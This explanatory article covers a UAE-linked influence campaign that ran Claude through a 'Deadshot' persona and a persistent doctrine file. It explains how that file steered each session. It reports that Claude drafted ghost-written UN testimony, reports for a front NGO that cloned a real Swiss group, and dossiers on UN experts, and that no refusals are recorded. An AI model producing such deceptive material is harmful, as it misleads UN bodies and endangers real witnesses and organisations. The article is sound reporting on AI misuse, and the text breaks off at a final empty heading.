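# The UAE-linked influence operation that used Claude against United Nations experts

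## What did Anthropic disclose, and who are the parties?

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that it had shut down a covert influence campaign, which it linked "with high confidence" to government officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The campaign mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans as a terrorist organisation, and several independent United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, where a civil war began in April 2023. A single actor ran the campaign through a Claude account. Anthropic named neither the actor nor the officials. Anthropic calls the case GTG-84002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its term for actors it catches abusing AI.

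Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from one case study, a few hundred words long, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic can see what a user asks Claude to plan and write, often before anyone outside has seen the result. Once the material leaves Claude, the company depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. The case study therefore gives a first-hand account of what the actor produced but much less detail about what happened next.

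### The September 2026 report

Anthropic published earlier threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The new one covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. These are influence operations, hacking, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another. The report's title gives only the month. The exact day comes from press coverage such as CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which led with other cases. Anthropic gave no start date for GTG-84002 and no date for the ban. The only calendar date in the case study is 4 June 2026, when accounts on X posted a burst of near-identical graphics about Sudanese Islamists.

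This is one of nine cases in the influence chapter. Others involved a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, a French advertising agency with about 70 invented news sites, and a Kenyan operator who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50. The actors ranged from governments and state media to firms that sell influence to clients. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and warned that they are not typical misuse, so they don't show how common state-linked campaigns like this one are.

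Anthropic defines an influence operation as an attempt to manipulate what people read and hear about public life, with the intent to deceive them, give them a distorted picture or covertly sway what they believe and do. The people behind it usually hide its origin, its sponsor or the fact that it is coordinated. The message itself can be true. An accurate statement about Sudan's army can be part of an influence operation if a government has it published under someone else's name. This matters here because some of the campaign's arguments have serious support from other sources.

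Descriptions of the operation's link to the UAE vary. Anthropic's heading calls the operation "UAE-directed", while the text beneath ties it to UAE government officials. News editors tended to use more careful wording in their headlines, choosing "UAE-linked" in both Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) and Sergie's *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (2026). The news agency AFP's Portuguese dispatch, *Emirados usaram IA contra especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (2026), says Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Emirati government itself. That is a different claim from one about officials, who can commission work that their government never approved. Anthropic did not identify a ministry or agency that gave the orders.

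### The UAE and the Muslim Brotherhood

The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf. Its capital is Abu Dhabi, and journalists also use that name to refer to its government. The Muslim Brotherhood began in Egypt in 1928 as a Sunni movement with pan-Islamic aims. It is now a loose group of national organisations that differ considerably in how they operate and how governments treat them. A movement that claims religious authority and organises people outside the state poses a problem for any hereditary ruler, and the UAE has been among the Brotherhood's most determined opponents.

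The campaign's stated purpose fits that hostility. Anthropic found that Claude received the same mission in hundreds of sessions, an operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The campaign had five lines of work, ranging from fake social media accounts to testimony for the UN, and several of them involved Sudan.

### Sudan's war

The war is between two former allies, the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. They clashed over, among other things, how to merge their troops during a planned transition to civilian rule, according to Reuters' *Millions of displaced Sudanese risk losing shelter as funds run low* (2026). *Civil War in Sudan*, a conflict tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that by August 2026 the army had retaken the capital, Khartoum, while the RSF held much of the western region of Darfur.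 The RSF was also besieging El-Obeid, a city whose fall would open a direct route to Khartoum.

The worst episode so far took place in El-Fasher, in Darfur. The RSF besieged the city for 18 months and built earth walls around it to starve the population. When the army withdrew in October 2025, the RSF and allied militias killed more than 6,000 people in the first three days, according to *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* from CSIS, a Washington research centre. UN investigators concluded that the RSF's actions there bore "the hallmarks of genocide". Any government that had armed the RSF would have to answer for its part in these actions.

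Sudan remains the world's largest displacement crisis. According to Reuters, over 13 million people were still displaced in early November 2026, about 8.6 million inside the country and more than 4.6 million abroad. Another 5.2 million had returned to their home areas, often to find houses and basic services destroyed. Some 15.4 million people urgently needed shelter and household goods, but aid agencies had the money to plan for only about one in ten of them. allAfrica's *Sudan's Suffering Is Plain for All to See Say Aid Teams* (2026), a UN News report, adds that donors had supplied 47 per cent of the $2.9 billion that the year's humanitarian plan required.

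Nobody has a reliable count of the dead in Sudan. By the war's third anniversary, ACLED, which logs violent events worldwide, had recorded at least 59,000 people killed, according to The Independent's *Officials warn Sudan conflict has been 'abandoned' as war enters fourth year* (2026). ACLED says its Sudan numbers should be treated as a conservative minimum. Aid workers cited by AFP put the toll above 200,000, without separating violent deaths from those caused by hunger and disease.

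Part of this gap comes from counting rules, as Paola Vesco and four other conflict researchers explain in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). ACLED counts only deaths it can tie to a specific incident, and it uses the most conservative figure when sources disagree. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research team, also records deaths known only as a total for a longer period or a wider area. For 2025, ACLED counts about 19,000 deaths and Uppsala more than 70,000. Much of the difference comes from El-Fasher, where Uppsala relies on a Yale University laboratory's estimate, based on survivors' reports and satellite images, that at least 60,000 people were killed. Vesco's team surveyed Uppsala's coders about how uncertain such numbers are, and put the plausible toll for that year at up to 100,000.

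Using Uppsala's figure for 2025 instead of ACLED's brings the running total to roughly 110,000 by April 2026. This excludes deaths from hunger and disease, which are probably numerous.

### Two accusations and two denials

Critics, including UN experts, have repeatedly accused the UAE of supporting the RSF and fuelling the war. Al-Monitor noted that a week before Anthropic's disclosure, a UN fact-finding mission had described RSF supply networks that ran partly through private businesses and recruiters in the UAE.

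The UAE has consistently denied this. When a non-governmental organisation published allegations in May 2025 about howitzers that had turned up in Sudan, the UAE replied in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the UAE Assistant Minister for Security and Military Affairs* (2025) that it was "not providing arms or military support to any of the warring parties". Five months later, days after the fall of El-Fasher, the same ministry issued a "categorical" denial in a press release on Sudan (2025). The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the UAE also told the UN mission it had investigated entities under its jurisdiction and found nothing to connect them with mercenaries in Sudan.

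The UAE describes itself as a donor and mediator in Sudan. The UAE Embassy's *Statement by the Embassy of the United Arab Emirates Regarding Sudan* calls the country the second-largest humanitarian donor to the Sudanese people, after the United States. It also cites the UAE's work with the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt toward a ceasefire.

The second accusation is against the army, whose opponents say it depends on Islamists with ties to the Muslim Brotherhood. The army denies such ties, according to AFP. The charge has some historical basis, since Islamists were a pillar of the government of Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 until 2019. The United States also backs the charge, and on 9 March 2026 it listed the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood as a terrorist organisation. The US State Department's *Designation of the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood* (2026) describes the group as the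 Sudanese Islamic Movement together with its armed wing, the al-Baraa Bin Malik Brigade. It states that the group has contributed more than 20,000 fighters to the war, and alleges that many of them received training and other support from Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The brigade fights on the army's side, so a denial of any connection is hard to sustain. But that doesn't show that the Brotherhood controls the army, or that the war is fundamentally a war against Islamists. The State Department's fighter numbers don't establish either claim.

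### Why the two quarrels meet

Anthropic's heading for the case names the Muslim Brotherhood, the Sudan conflict and the UN's accountability bodies, but the company does not explain why one operator would work on all three. The explanation below is an inference, though the UAE's public diplomacy gives it considerable support.

On 26 February 2026, the war in Sudan came up at the Human Rights Council, the 47-state UN body in Geneva that debates human rights and appoints experts and inquiries. Sudan's representative accused the UAE, and the Emirati diplomat Khalifa Al Mazrouei used the right of reply. *UAE refutes false claims made by parties to conflict in Sudan* (2026), published by the UAE's state news agency, WAM, reports that he called the accusations baseless and criticised the army for drone attacks on hospitals and markets. He also cited what he described as credible evidence of chemical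 weapons, and accused the army of trying to avoid answering for its ties to extremists, especially groups connected to the Muslim Brotherhood. He concluded that the army's record had destroyed its credibility before the Council.

If the war is a struggle between an army and a militia that massacred civilians in El-Fasher, outsiders will naturally ask who supplied the militia. Presenting it as a fight against the Brotherhood, Islamists whom Washington lists as terrorists, shifts attention to the army. It also casts doubt on the UAE's chief accuser and makes sympathy for the militia look like counter-terrorism. The same message serves the UAE in both its old quarrel with the Brotherhood and its newer one over Sudan. Al Mazrouei made the case openly, under his country's name, which is ordinary diplomacy. The campaign that Anthropic describes pushed a similar line through accounts and organisations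 that hid their sponsor.

The files on UN experts make most sense as a defence of the UAE's reputation, because Anthropic reports that the experts had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan and mentions no connection between them and the Brotherhood. The posts about Sudanese Islamists may simply have been part of a wider effort against the Brotherhood, since the UAE's hostility to it is much older than the war and the mission given to Claude was global. The campaign's arguments overlap with official Emirati ones, but that is weak evidence of who was behind it, since anyone who sympathised with the UAE could have borrowed them.

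## How was Claude used to run the operation?

The actor used Claude through a private platform, where it ran as an AI persona named "Deadshot". A persona is a name and role that someone writes into a model's instructions, and Anthropic mentions no special training or altered model behind this one. The actor seems to have used Deadshot only internally, since Anthropic reports no case of it posting in public or talking to anyone else.

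Anthropic has not described the platform. It was most likely a program that sent the actor's requests to Claude through Anthropic's developer interface and displayed the replies. Many businesses run customer-service bots this way. Whoever controls such a program also controls the text the model receives before each request, and the operation depended on this control.

### The doctrine file

By default, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works only with the general knowledge and habits it gained in training and the text of the current conversation. A company that wants its chatbot to have a certain name, tone and set of forbidden topics therefore has its software insert the same instructions, which users normally never see, at the start of every conversation.

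The actor did the same with a political programme. The platform's setup contained what Anthropic calls a master doctrine file. It set out "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" against the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The company has not explained the mechanics, but files like this generally work as follows:

1. The actor opens a new session, and the platform puts the doctrine file ahead of anything the actor types.
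2. The actor adds a topic, such as a news story, and asks for a document.
3. Claude generates its answer from the whole text, so the aims in the file shape the result along with the request.
4. The session ends and Claude retains none of it. The next session opens with the same file, and so with the same mission.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the actor pasted in an article about a Brotherhood-linked charity in Europe and asked for a two-page brief. Without the file, Claude would probably summarise the article neutrally or ask who the brief was for. The file supplies the purpose and the intended reader, so one line of instruction is enough. The actor can also easily change policy for all later sessions by editing the file.

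Persistent files were common among the influence operations that Anthropic caught. Some actors reused doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Others kept lists of banned words, approved sources or rules for evading detection, and one was preparing a course to teach the workflow. When many people produce content, a shared file lets them work without coordinating or even knowing each other. A file also helps a lone actor stay consistent across very different jobs, such as a UN speech and a social media campaign.

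The most elaborate version belonged to an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Its members shared an AI agent called Viktor, which had long-term memory files for each workspace. The members updated these files over time, and one member loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic does not claim that Deadshot had this autonomy. It says that one actor managed every line of work and that the file repeated a fixed mission.

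Claude went along with an openly stated plan to dismantle a movement, and the UAE case study mentions no refusals. Either there were none or Anthropic left them out. Anthropic does report refusals in other cases. Claude would not name real people as militants for the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and it identified a dossier in a Malaysian election operation as material for political defamation. In the UAE case, Claude may have complied because many of the requests looked ordinary one at a time, since governments and think tanks openly write hostile briefs about the Brotherhood. That explanation is less convincing for the ghost-written testimony and the copied NGO, where the deception was part of the task.

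### From a topic to a finished document

The actor supplied a real-world topic and ready-made doctrine. According to Anthropic, Claude turned these into official-looking intelligence briefs, testimony for other people to deliver, lists of targets with a profile of each person, and "cloned identity reports". Anthropic doesn't explain that last term, but it probably means reports that carried the name of an organisation whose identity the actor had copied.

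The actor prepared several of these documents for direct delivery to senior UAE officials. Some of Claude's work was therefore meant for the people behind the campaign, and the rest for outsiders who would not know its source. An operation with a sponsor has to inform that sponsor and justify its costs, and a model that writes convincing official prose can help with both.

The work fell into five lines, which the actor ran at the same time:

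- a network of about 300 inauthentic social media accounts;
- a front NGO that published human rights reports under an identity copied from a real Swiss organisation;
- testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council;
- personal files on members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists;
- counter-dossiers on the UAE's critics among the UN experts, whose formal title is Special Rapporteur.

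Anthropic has published none of the prompts and only fragments of the doctrine file. It doesn't say how many documents Claude produced or in which languages. It did give counts for other operations, including 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for the French advertising agency and at least 1,500 headlines for a fake-news producer in Bangladesh. For this one it gives only "hundreds of sessions", and a session can be a single question or a day of drafting. Without a start date, readers also can't work out how fast the actor was producing material.

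The exact model is also unknown. Across the cases in its report, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (from smallest to largest). The only case involving its newer Fable or Mythos classes was unrelated, so Deadshot did not run on those.

### The account network

Anthropic says that the actor built, managed and funded about 300 "inauthentic influencer" accounts. That phrase could describe invented people, or real people who took money to post and hid the fact, as local influencers commonly do for agencies in Kenya. Sergie wrote of "fake social-media accounts", which suggests invented people. The funding is consistent with either reading, because convincing fake accounts also cost money.

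Anthropic also found internal reporting that called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". Praise for a government can look like public opinion when it comes from hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts, but it persuades few people when it comes from the government itself. Anthropic treats the remark as an admission that the network was hiding state direction. The finding that a single source funded and coordinated the accounts supports this reading, because such a network only appears independent. Without that finding, the phrase could be an honest boast about editorial freedom.

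Anthropic has shown only one example of the network's output, the burst of graphics posted on X on 4 June 2026. The graphics carried the hashtag #SudanIslamists and linked the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability across the region. Matching images are a common sign of coordination, though open supporters of a cause also share ready-made material. Anthropic does not say how many of the 300 accounts took part.

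The posts came a day after the anniversary of 3 June 2019, when security forces killed protesters at a sit-in outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. Build Up's *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report June 2026* (2026), which draws on Facebook, X and TikTok, records a spike in argument over who was to blame. Army supporters accused the RSF, while RSF-aligned accounts accused the army and Islamist networks. A hashtag about Sudanese Islamists would have fitted into that argument, but there is no evidence that the actor chose the date for this reason.

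Build Up's list of eight days in June with spikes in online activity does not include 4 June, and none of its entries mentions the hashtag. This suggests that the campaign did not dominate Sudanese discussion. It is weaker evidence about foreign readers, because Build Up follows selected accounts and keywords and could have missed an English hashtag aimed at people outside Sudan.

It is uncertain how much of the network's material came from Claude. Al-Monitor reported that Claude generated social media content, but Anthropic's list of finished products contains no posts. Claude has no image generator, as Anthropic notes in its Bangladesh case, but it can lay out a graphic in code. The operator in the Central African Republic used it to make graphics. Deadshot may have designed the June images, supplied only their wording, or had nothing to do with them.

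An earlier network gives some idea of what AI-written posts on this subject look like to outside observers. Marc Owen Jones (2026), in *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan*, examined about 50 X accounts, active mainly in the second half of 2025, that praised the UAE and blamed Sudan's suffering on the army and the Brotherhood, in Arabic and English. Most of their posts were about sport, technology or other harmless subjects, and a smaller share were political. They often replied directly to journalists and influencers, so they could be noticed without a large following.

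Jones had no access to the prompts and had to judge from the text. The accounts used unnatural idioms, and several repeated slogans such as "Brotherhood in Uniform" word for word. Jones took this as a sign of central prompting. Standing instructions like a doctrine file could well produce such repetition, but people copying from the same briefing sheet would too. The repetition is therefore better evidence of coordination than of AI.

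The results were modest. The accounts posted about 30 original tweets a day over three months and drew roughly 137,000 impressions, or about 50 per tweet if both figures cover the same period. Many real users accused the accounts of being bots. Jones did not identify the operator, and there is no evidence of a connection to Deadshot.

### The front NGO

The actor also created an organisation that posed as an independent NGO. It copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports under that identity. Anthropic has not named either organisation or said what the reports contained, how many there were, or whether the imitation extended to a website or a legal registration.

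Anthropic calls the reports "state-authored" but also says that Claude produced reports under cloned identities. It has not said who did what, but most likely officials, or the actor on their behalf, decided what the reports would argue and Claude did at least some of the drafting.

A copied identity comes with a history that journalists and diplomats can look up, which a newly invented NGO lacks. Anthropic gives no reason for the choice of a Swiss identity, but it may also have appealed because the Human Rights Council meets in Geneva, where a Swiss rights group would seem at home. For the UN testimony, the actor borrowed a second identity, that of a real Sudanese human rights organisation.

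About two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a similar front, the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. On its website, the institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

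Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings.

Both fronts relied on other people's reputations, but they used AI for different jobs. The Russian operators had ChatGPT write social media posts advertising the institute, but the articles and country reports on its website did not come from OpenAI's models. Deadshot helped produce the substance of the campaign, including reports and speeches. Copied articles can fill a website, but a government that wants to make a new argument about Sudan to a particular audience in Geneva needs original text. A model can produce that faster and more cheaply than people can.

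### What AI added, and what people supplied

The five lines of work call for different skills, and an ordinary team might include a political analyst, a human rights writer, a speechwriter, a researcher and someone to run the accounts. Here one person handled all of it using one Claude account. Anthropic says of influence operations in general that this kind of work "would otherwise need a staffed program office". That judgement seems right, but the company has not estimated the hours saved or the size of the team that Claude replaced.

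"A single actor" describes who used the account, not everyone involved in the operation. The testimony needed two people to deliver it, the doctrine file named officials who were to receive the work, and the internal reporting on the network presumably had readers.

Anthropic also found that people were using AI to plan and set up influence operations as well as to produce their content. The clearest examples are the Iranian cases, in which staff of state propaganda bodies used Claude to write operating manuals, design systems of personas and plan when to amplify particular messages. A Turkish company used it to build software for running about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia, including routines that made new accounts look established before they were put to use. Deadshot's profiles and target lists are in the same category because they helped the actor decide whom to approach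 or attack.

Claude's part in building the rest of the UAE operation is less clear. According to Anthropic, the doctrine was ready-made, so the main political aims existed before Claude began a given task. In Kenya, too, the operator settled the message before Claude wrote any tweets. The UAE actor also funded the network and controlled its accounts. Claude may have helped manage them, as it did in the Malaysian case, but Anthropic doesn't say so. No model could have created the reputations of the two real organisations, which the actor simply took.

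Brandt wrote of the Russian case that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations, and that description also fits this operation. Front organisations and ghost-written speeches are much older than language models, but it now takes few people to run several such projects at once and keep their arguments consistent.

By using a model in place of a larger staff, the actor also avoided some of the risk that writers and researchers might talk or leave with documents. But this put the mission statement and the names of the intended recipients where an AI company could find them. The Russian operators also exposed themselves by using a model. They had asked ChatGPT for little more than publicity posts, but OpenAI's investigation of those posts led it to the institute behind them.

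## How did the operation target the UN's human rights system?

Two of the campaign's five lines of work concerned the UN's human rights system in Geneva. The actor wrote speeches for a session of the Human Rights Council and compiled files on experts the Council appoints. The Council, which cannot send troops or impose sanctions, works mainly through investigation and publicity, so a government criticized there has good reason to care who speaks and whether listeners believe the experts.

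### How an NGO gets to speak

States dominate the Council's debates, but non-governmental organisations can also speak. They first need consultative status, a form of accreditation that the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants through its Committee on NGOs, as CoNGO's *How to Get NGO Voice Heard, Presence Registered, and Expertise Shared* explains. The committee consists of 19 states, so governments decide which of their potential critics are accredited.

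Once an NGO has this status, it chooses its own representatives. The UN Human Rights Council's practical guide for NGOs requires a letter of accreditation before each session. To speak in a particular debate, the NGO must also register for a slot.

A group without consultative status can still speak if an accredited NGO lends it a slot. Under the procedure described by ISHR Academy, a training site run by the International Service for Human Rights in Geneva, the accredited NGO registers and the guest speaks in that NGO's name. If a different organisation provided the guest's entry pass, the NGO with the slot must send the UN human rights office a signed letter of authorisation. The NGO will probably want to work on the text too, since the statement goes out under its name.

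These steps confirm that an accredited NGO vouches for the speaker. They don't include checking who wrote the speech, or whether the speaker really belongs to a third organisation they claim to represent. In practice, the UN relies on the accredited NGO to know who it is vouching for.

According to the UN Human Rights Council's calendar, each speaker in the debate on Sudan at the Council's 62nd session had a minute and a half. That is enough time for about 200 words, which is too few to present much evidence, so listeners depend heavily on who the speaker appears to be.

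### The ghost-written testimony

The 62nd session ran from 15 June to early July 2026. Anthropic found that the actor used Claude to write complete testimony for two named people to deliver there, under the borrowed identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. On the actor's instructions, neither speech mentioned the UAE. Anthropic has not published the speeches or identified the people or the organisation.

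According to Anthropic, the operation aimed to get material "serving a party to the Sudan conflict" to the UN as the words of independent local witnesses. Anthropic doesn't name the party. The RSF is the obvious candidate, as one of the two main belligerents, but the phrase could also mean the UAE.

It is also unclear what the two people knew. They may have been willing participants, or activists who accepted help from someone they took for a colleague, or the actor may have used their names without asking. The word "borrowed" suggests that the Sudanese organisation did not agree to this, but Anthropic doesn't say so outright.

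Leaving out the UAE made sense for a campaign that served it, because praise for the country from a Sudanese witness would have looked odd and a denial would have reminded listeners of the accusation. Anthropic has not described what the speeches argued, but if they followed the doctrine file, they probably focused on the army and its Islamist allies.

Other speakers at the session did name the UAE. During an urgent debate on El-Obeid, the city under RSF siege, NGOs asked the Council to urge the UAE to end its support for the RSF, "including its military support", according to the International Commission of Jurists' *HRC62* (2026). A Sudanese group that blamed only the army would have shifted attention away from the RSF and the UAE. The Council would also soon have to decide whether to continue its fact-finding mission on Sudan, which it had extended for just one year in autumn 2025.

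The UAE openly puts its case to the Council. Aletihad's *UAE refutes false accusations made before Human Rights Council* (2026) reports that the Emirati diplomat Shahad Matar used the right of reply on 25 February 2026 to reject Sudan's accusations as false and baseless. Everyone in the room knew that Matar represented the UAE and could allow for its interest in the matter, which listeners can't do when a speaker poses as independent.

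The disguise also makes one source look like several. A diplomat might hear an argument from a Sudanese witness, read it in an NGO report and then see hundreds of social media accounts repeat it. She would reasonably give it more weight than if an embassy had sent it to her three times.

False testimony can hurt real witnesses. Mohamed Chande Othman, who chairs the fact-finding mission, told the Council in September that all the warring parties were intimidating witnesses and human rights defenders, including for cooperating with the mission (UNOG Newsroom, *HRC63*, 2026). A Sudanese organisation could therefore suffer reprisals for statements falsely attributed to it. If the false testimony were exposed, governments would also have an excuse to dismiss genuine witnesses.

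The speeches may still have contained accurate claims, since the UN mission has found that some of the army's attacks may amount to war crimes.

### Was the testimony delivered?

Anthropic gives two different accounts of whether the operation's speeches were delivered. Its overview of trends in influence operations lists "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The case study says only that the actor wrote the speeches "with the goal of having them delivered", and that Anthropic cannot confirm whether any of them reached their intended audience. The overview almost certainly refers to this case, because the same sentence mentions counter-dossiers on Special Rapporteurs. Both passages were still on Anthropic's page, uncorrected, on 2 December 2026.

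The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a speech read out in a live session would ordinarily have reached its audience. Anthropic may know that the two people spoke but not whether they used Claude's text. A simpler explanation is that "written for delivery" became "delivered" in the overview. The case study is more specific and cautious, so delivery is best treated as unconfirmed for now.

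UN records could help, since Council meetings are on video and the accompanying pages list the speakers. UN Web TV's *2nd Meeting* (2026) covers part of the session's debate with the fact-finding mission and names 16 NGO speakers and their organisations. UN Web TV's *Urgent debate on the human rights situation in and around El Obeid* (2026) lists another 16 entries, some for the same people. The UN may also hold written texts of the statements. At the start of the next session, the Council's President asked all participants to upload their oral statements as Word files, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

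An outsider still couldn't identify the testimony from these lists. A speech on Sudan that doesn't mention the UAE isn't suspicious in itself. If the borrowed organisation lacks consultative status, the list would show the NGO that lent the slot. Sudan could also have come up elsewhere, as the Council held 25 interactive dialogues during the session, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The United Nations Human Rights Council held its sixty-second regular session* (2026).

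The two people could instead have appeared at a side event, one of the smaller meetings that states and NGOs organise around the session. Panellists at side events don't need consultative status, and ISHR Academy says the events are livestreamed only if the sponsors arrange it. A side event would fit the looser wording of the case study, though not Anthropic's phrase about a live Council session.

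Anthropic is in a much better position to find out, because it has the two names and the text of the speeches and could compare them with the speaker lists and videos. It doesn't report having done this. Without the names, guessing would mostly cast suspicion on people who do genuine and sometimes dangerous human rights work.

### Earlier abuse of NGO access

Governments have used NGO seats at the Council before. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported in 2025 that a growing number of Chinese NGOs had appeared in Geneva over the previous seven years and that their delegates set out to disrupt proceedings. Human rights groups call such bodies government-organised non-governmental organisations, or GONGOs.

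A GONGO is a real organisation that the government behind it has to get through the accreditation process. The UAE-linked actor instead tried to take the identity of an existing group. This takes less work but is riskier, because the real group may see its name on a speaker list or in a video and object.

The formal checks apply mostly to accredited organisations. The International Service for Human Rights' handbook on consultative status (ISHR, 2017) sets out these organisations' obligations and the penalties for breaking the rules. It also covers the politics of the Committee on NGOs and includes advice for groups whose applications the committee continually defers. Stricter vetting might keep out more front groups, but it would give the committee's member states another way to exclude independent critics.

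A report summarised on humanrightsdefenders.blog recommends that the UN distinguish clearly between independent and state-organised NGOs and document the presence and impact of the state-organised ones. This could expose a state-organised NGO but would do little to stop an impostor from using an independent group's name. An NGO that is about to lend its speaking slot can guard against impostors more simply by contacting the group the speaker claims to represent, through an address it already trusts, and asking whether it sent the speaker.

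### The files on Special Rapporteurs

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Council appoints to report on a theme, such as torture, or on a country. Rapporteurs are not UN staff and receive no salary for this work. They visit countries that agree to admit them, write to governments about alleged abuses and report their findings to the Council. They also comment publicly, often with other experts. After the fall of El-Fasher, for example, a group of UN experts said in a joint statement on the city that they were "horrified by the scale and brutality of the crimes".

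No government has to obey a rapporteur, but diplomats, courts and journalists use a rapporteur's findings because they come from someone with no stake in the dispute. Proof that a rapporteur had taken money from a rival government would damage the findings' credibility even if every fact in them was correct. A government that can't easily refute a report may find it easier to attack its author.

Anthropic reports that the actor compiled "counter-accountability dossiers" on rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. It doesn't say how many dossiers there were, which rapporteurs they covered or what they contained. As with the testimony, Anthropic cannot confirm that the dossiers reached their intended audience.

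Compiling a file on a critic can be legitimate, since governments regularly answer UN reports and a serious answer takes research. On 7 September 2026, three days before Anthropic's disclosure, the Council's President, Sidharto Reza Suryodipuro, accepted that anyone can disagree with the experts and their reports, but rejected insults, threats and "efforts aimed at undermining their independence and integrity", according to the United Nations transcript. He also expressed regret over personal attacks on certain experts. He named no one, and there is no sign that he had this operation in mind.

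By that standard, it would be legitimate to compile a file testing a rapporteur's claims about arms shipments, but not one gathering personal material to discredit the rapporteur. "Counter-accountability" suggests an effort to help the UAE avoid scrutiny, but the term is Anthropic's and doesn't show which kind of file the actor produced.

Public criticism of the UAE is also weak evidence that the actor had a file on the critic. News reports use "UN experts" for people in several different posts, including members of the fact-finding mission and of the Security Council's sanctions panel. These members are not Special Rapporteurs, and Anthropic mentions no files on them. A rapporteur's signature on a statement about RSF atrocities does not show that the actor had a file on that person either.

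### What UN investigators have found about the UAE

The most detailed recent findings come from the fact-finding mission, a three-member inquiry that the Council established. In September 2026 it reported on the weapons, fighters and supply networks that sustain the war. According to Africanews (2026), it found that "individuals and entities operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE had played a significant role in networks that helped the RSF by recruiting, financing and transporting foreign military contractors and providing other military support.

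The mission documented up to 2,000 former Colombian military contractors who operated combat drones, artillery and other advanced weapons alongside RSF units, according to Global Issues' *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (2026). Othman added in his speech to the Council, carried by UNOG Newsroom, that Colombians had helped run the RSF's drone operations before and during the capture of El-Fasher. The wider network moved weapons, drone equipment and personnel by air, land and sea to Nyala and other areas under RSF control. It linked people and companies in the UAE with others in Chad, south-eastern Libya and Puntland, a region of Somalia.

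The mission's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. These findings are about people and companies and don't establish that the UAE's government ordered or paid for the supplies.

The UAE again denied involvement in the war or arming either side, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. According to The National, the UAE also supported extending the UN arms embargo from Darfur to all of Sudan and asked for an "objective, impartial and evidence-based methodology". The mission noted the UAE's submissions, welcomed its stated commitment to regulating private actors and acknowledged its humanitarian aid.

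Taken literally, the denial is compatible with much of the finding, because companies can ship weapons from a country whose government has sent none. But Othman argued that states must also take reasonable steps to prevent violations when the risk is clear and foreseeable. He called on them to investigate people and companies under their jurisdiction that illicitly support the warring parties. The UAE says it did investigate and found nothing connecting such entities with mercenaries, which conflicts with the mission's findings.

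The mission has so far examined the army's foreign suppliers in less detail, and Othman told the Council that this part of the inquiry was at an initial stage. But the mission has found that the army used foreign-supplied drones to attack civilian sites, including a market in Blue Nile state, which was the focus of The National's report.

Both sides cite the reports of the sanctions panel, which monitors the embargo on Darfur for the Security Council. In January 2024 the panel said accusations that the UAE was sending the RSF weapons through Chad were credible. After a later report, in April 2025, the UAE's ambassador to the UN, Mohamed Abushahab, said that it "does not make a single finding against the UAE", according to Virgin Radio Dubai. The Emirati newspaper Gulf News went further and said the report had refuted the army's allegations (Rasheed, *UN report refutes Sudanese army claims,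 UAE Permanent Mission issues statement*), although the absence of a finding against the UAE would not disprove them.

The panel's work came up again in February 2026, when the Sudanese activist Hala Alkarib addressed the Security Council. According to Arab News' *UN Security Council urged to put pressure on UAE*, Alkarib said the panel and international NGOs had documented military equipment reaching Darfur, including from the UAE.

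Sudan also brought a case against the UAE at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court removed the case from its list on 5 May 2025, as JURIST's *HRW urges Germany to confront UAE over role in Sudan atrocities* (2026) recounts. The court decided that it lacked jurisdiction and did not rule on whether the accusation was true.

The dispute has since extended to the race for UN Secretary-General, in which the Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh was a candidate in October 2026. Human Rights Watch criticised her in *EAU : La candidate au poste de Secrétaire générale de l’ONU* (2026) for continuing to deny the UAE's role in serious abuses in Sudan and Yemen.

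## Who else was targeted, and does this fit earlier campaigns attributed to the UAE?

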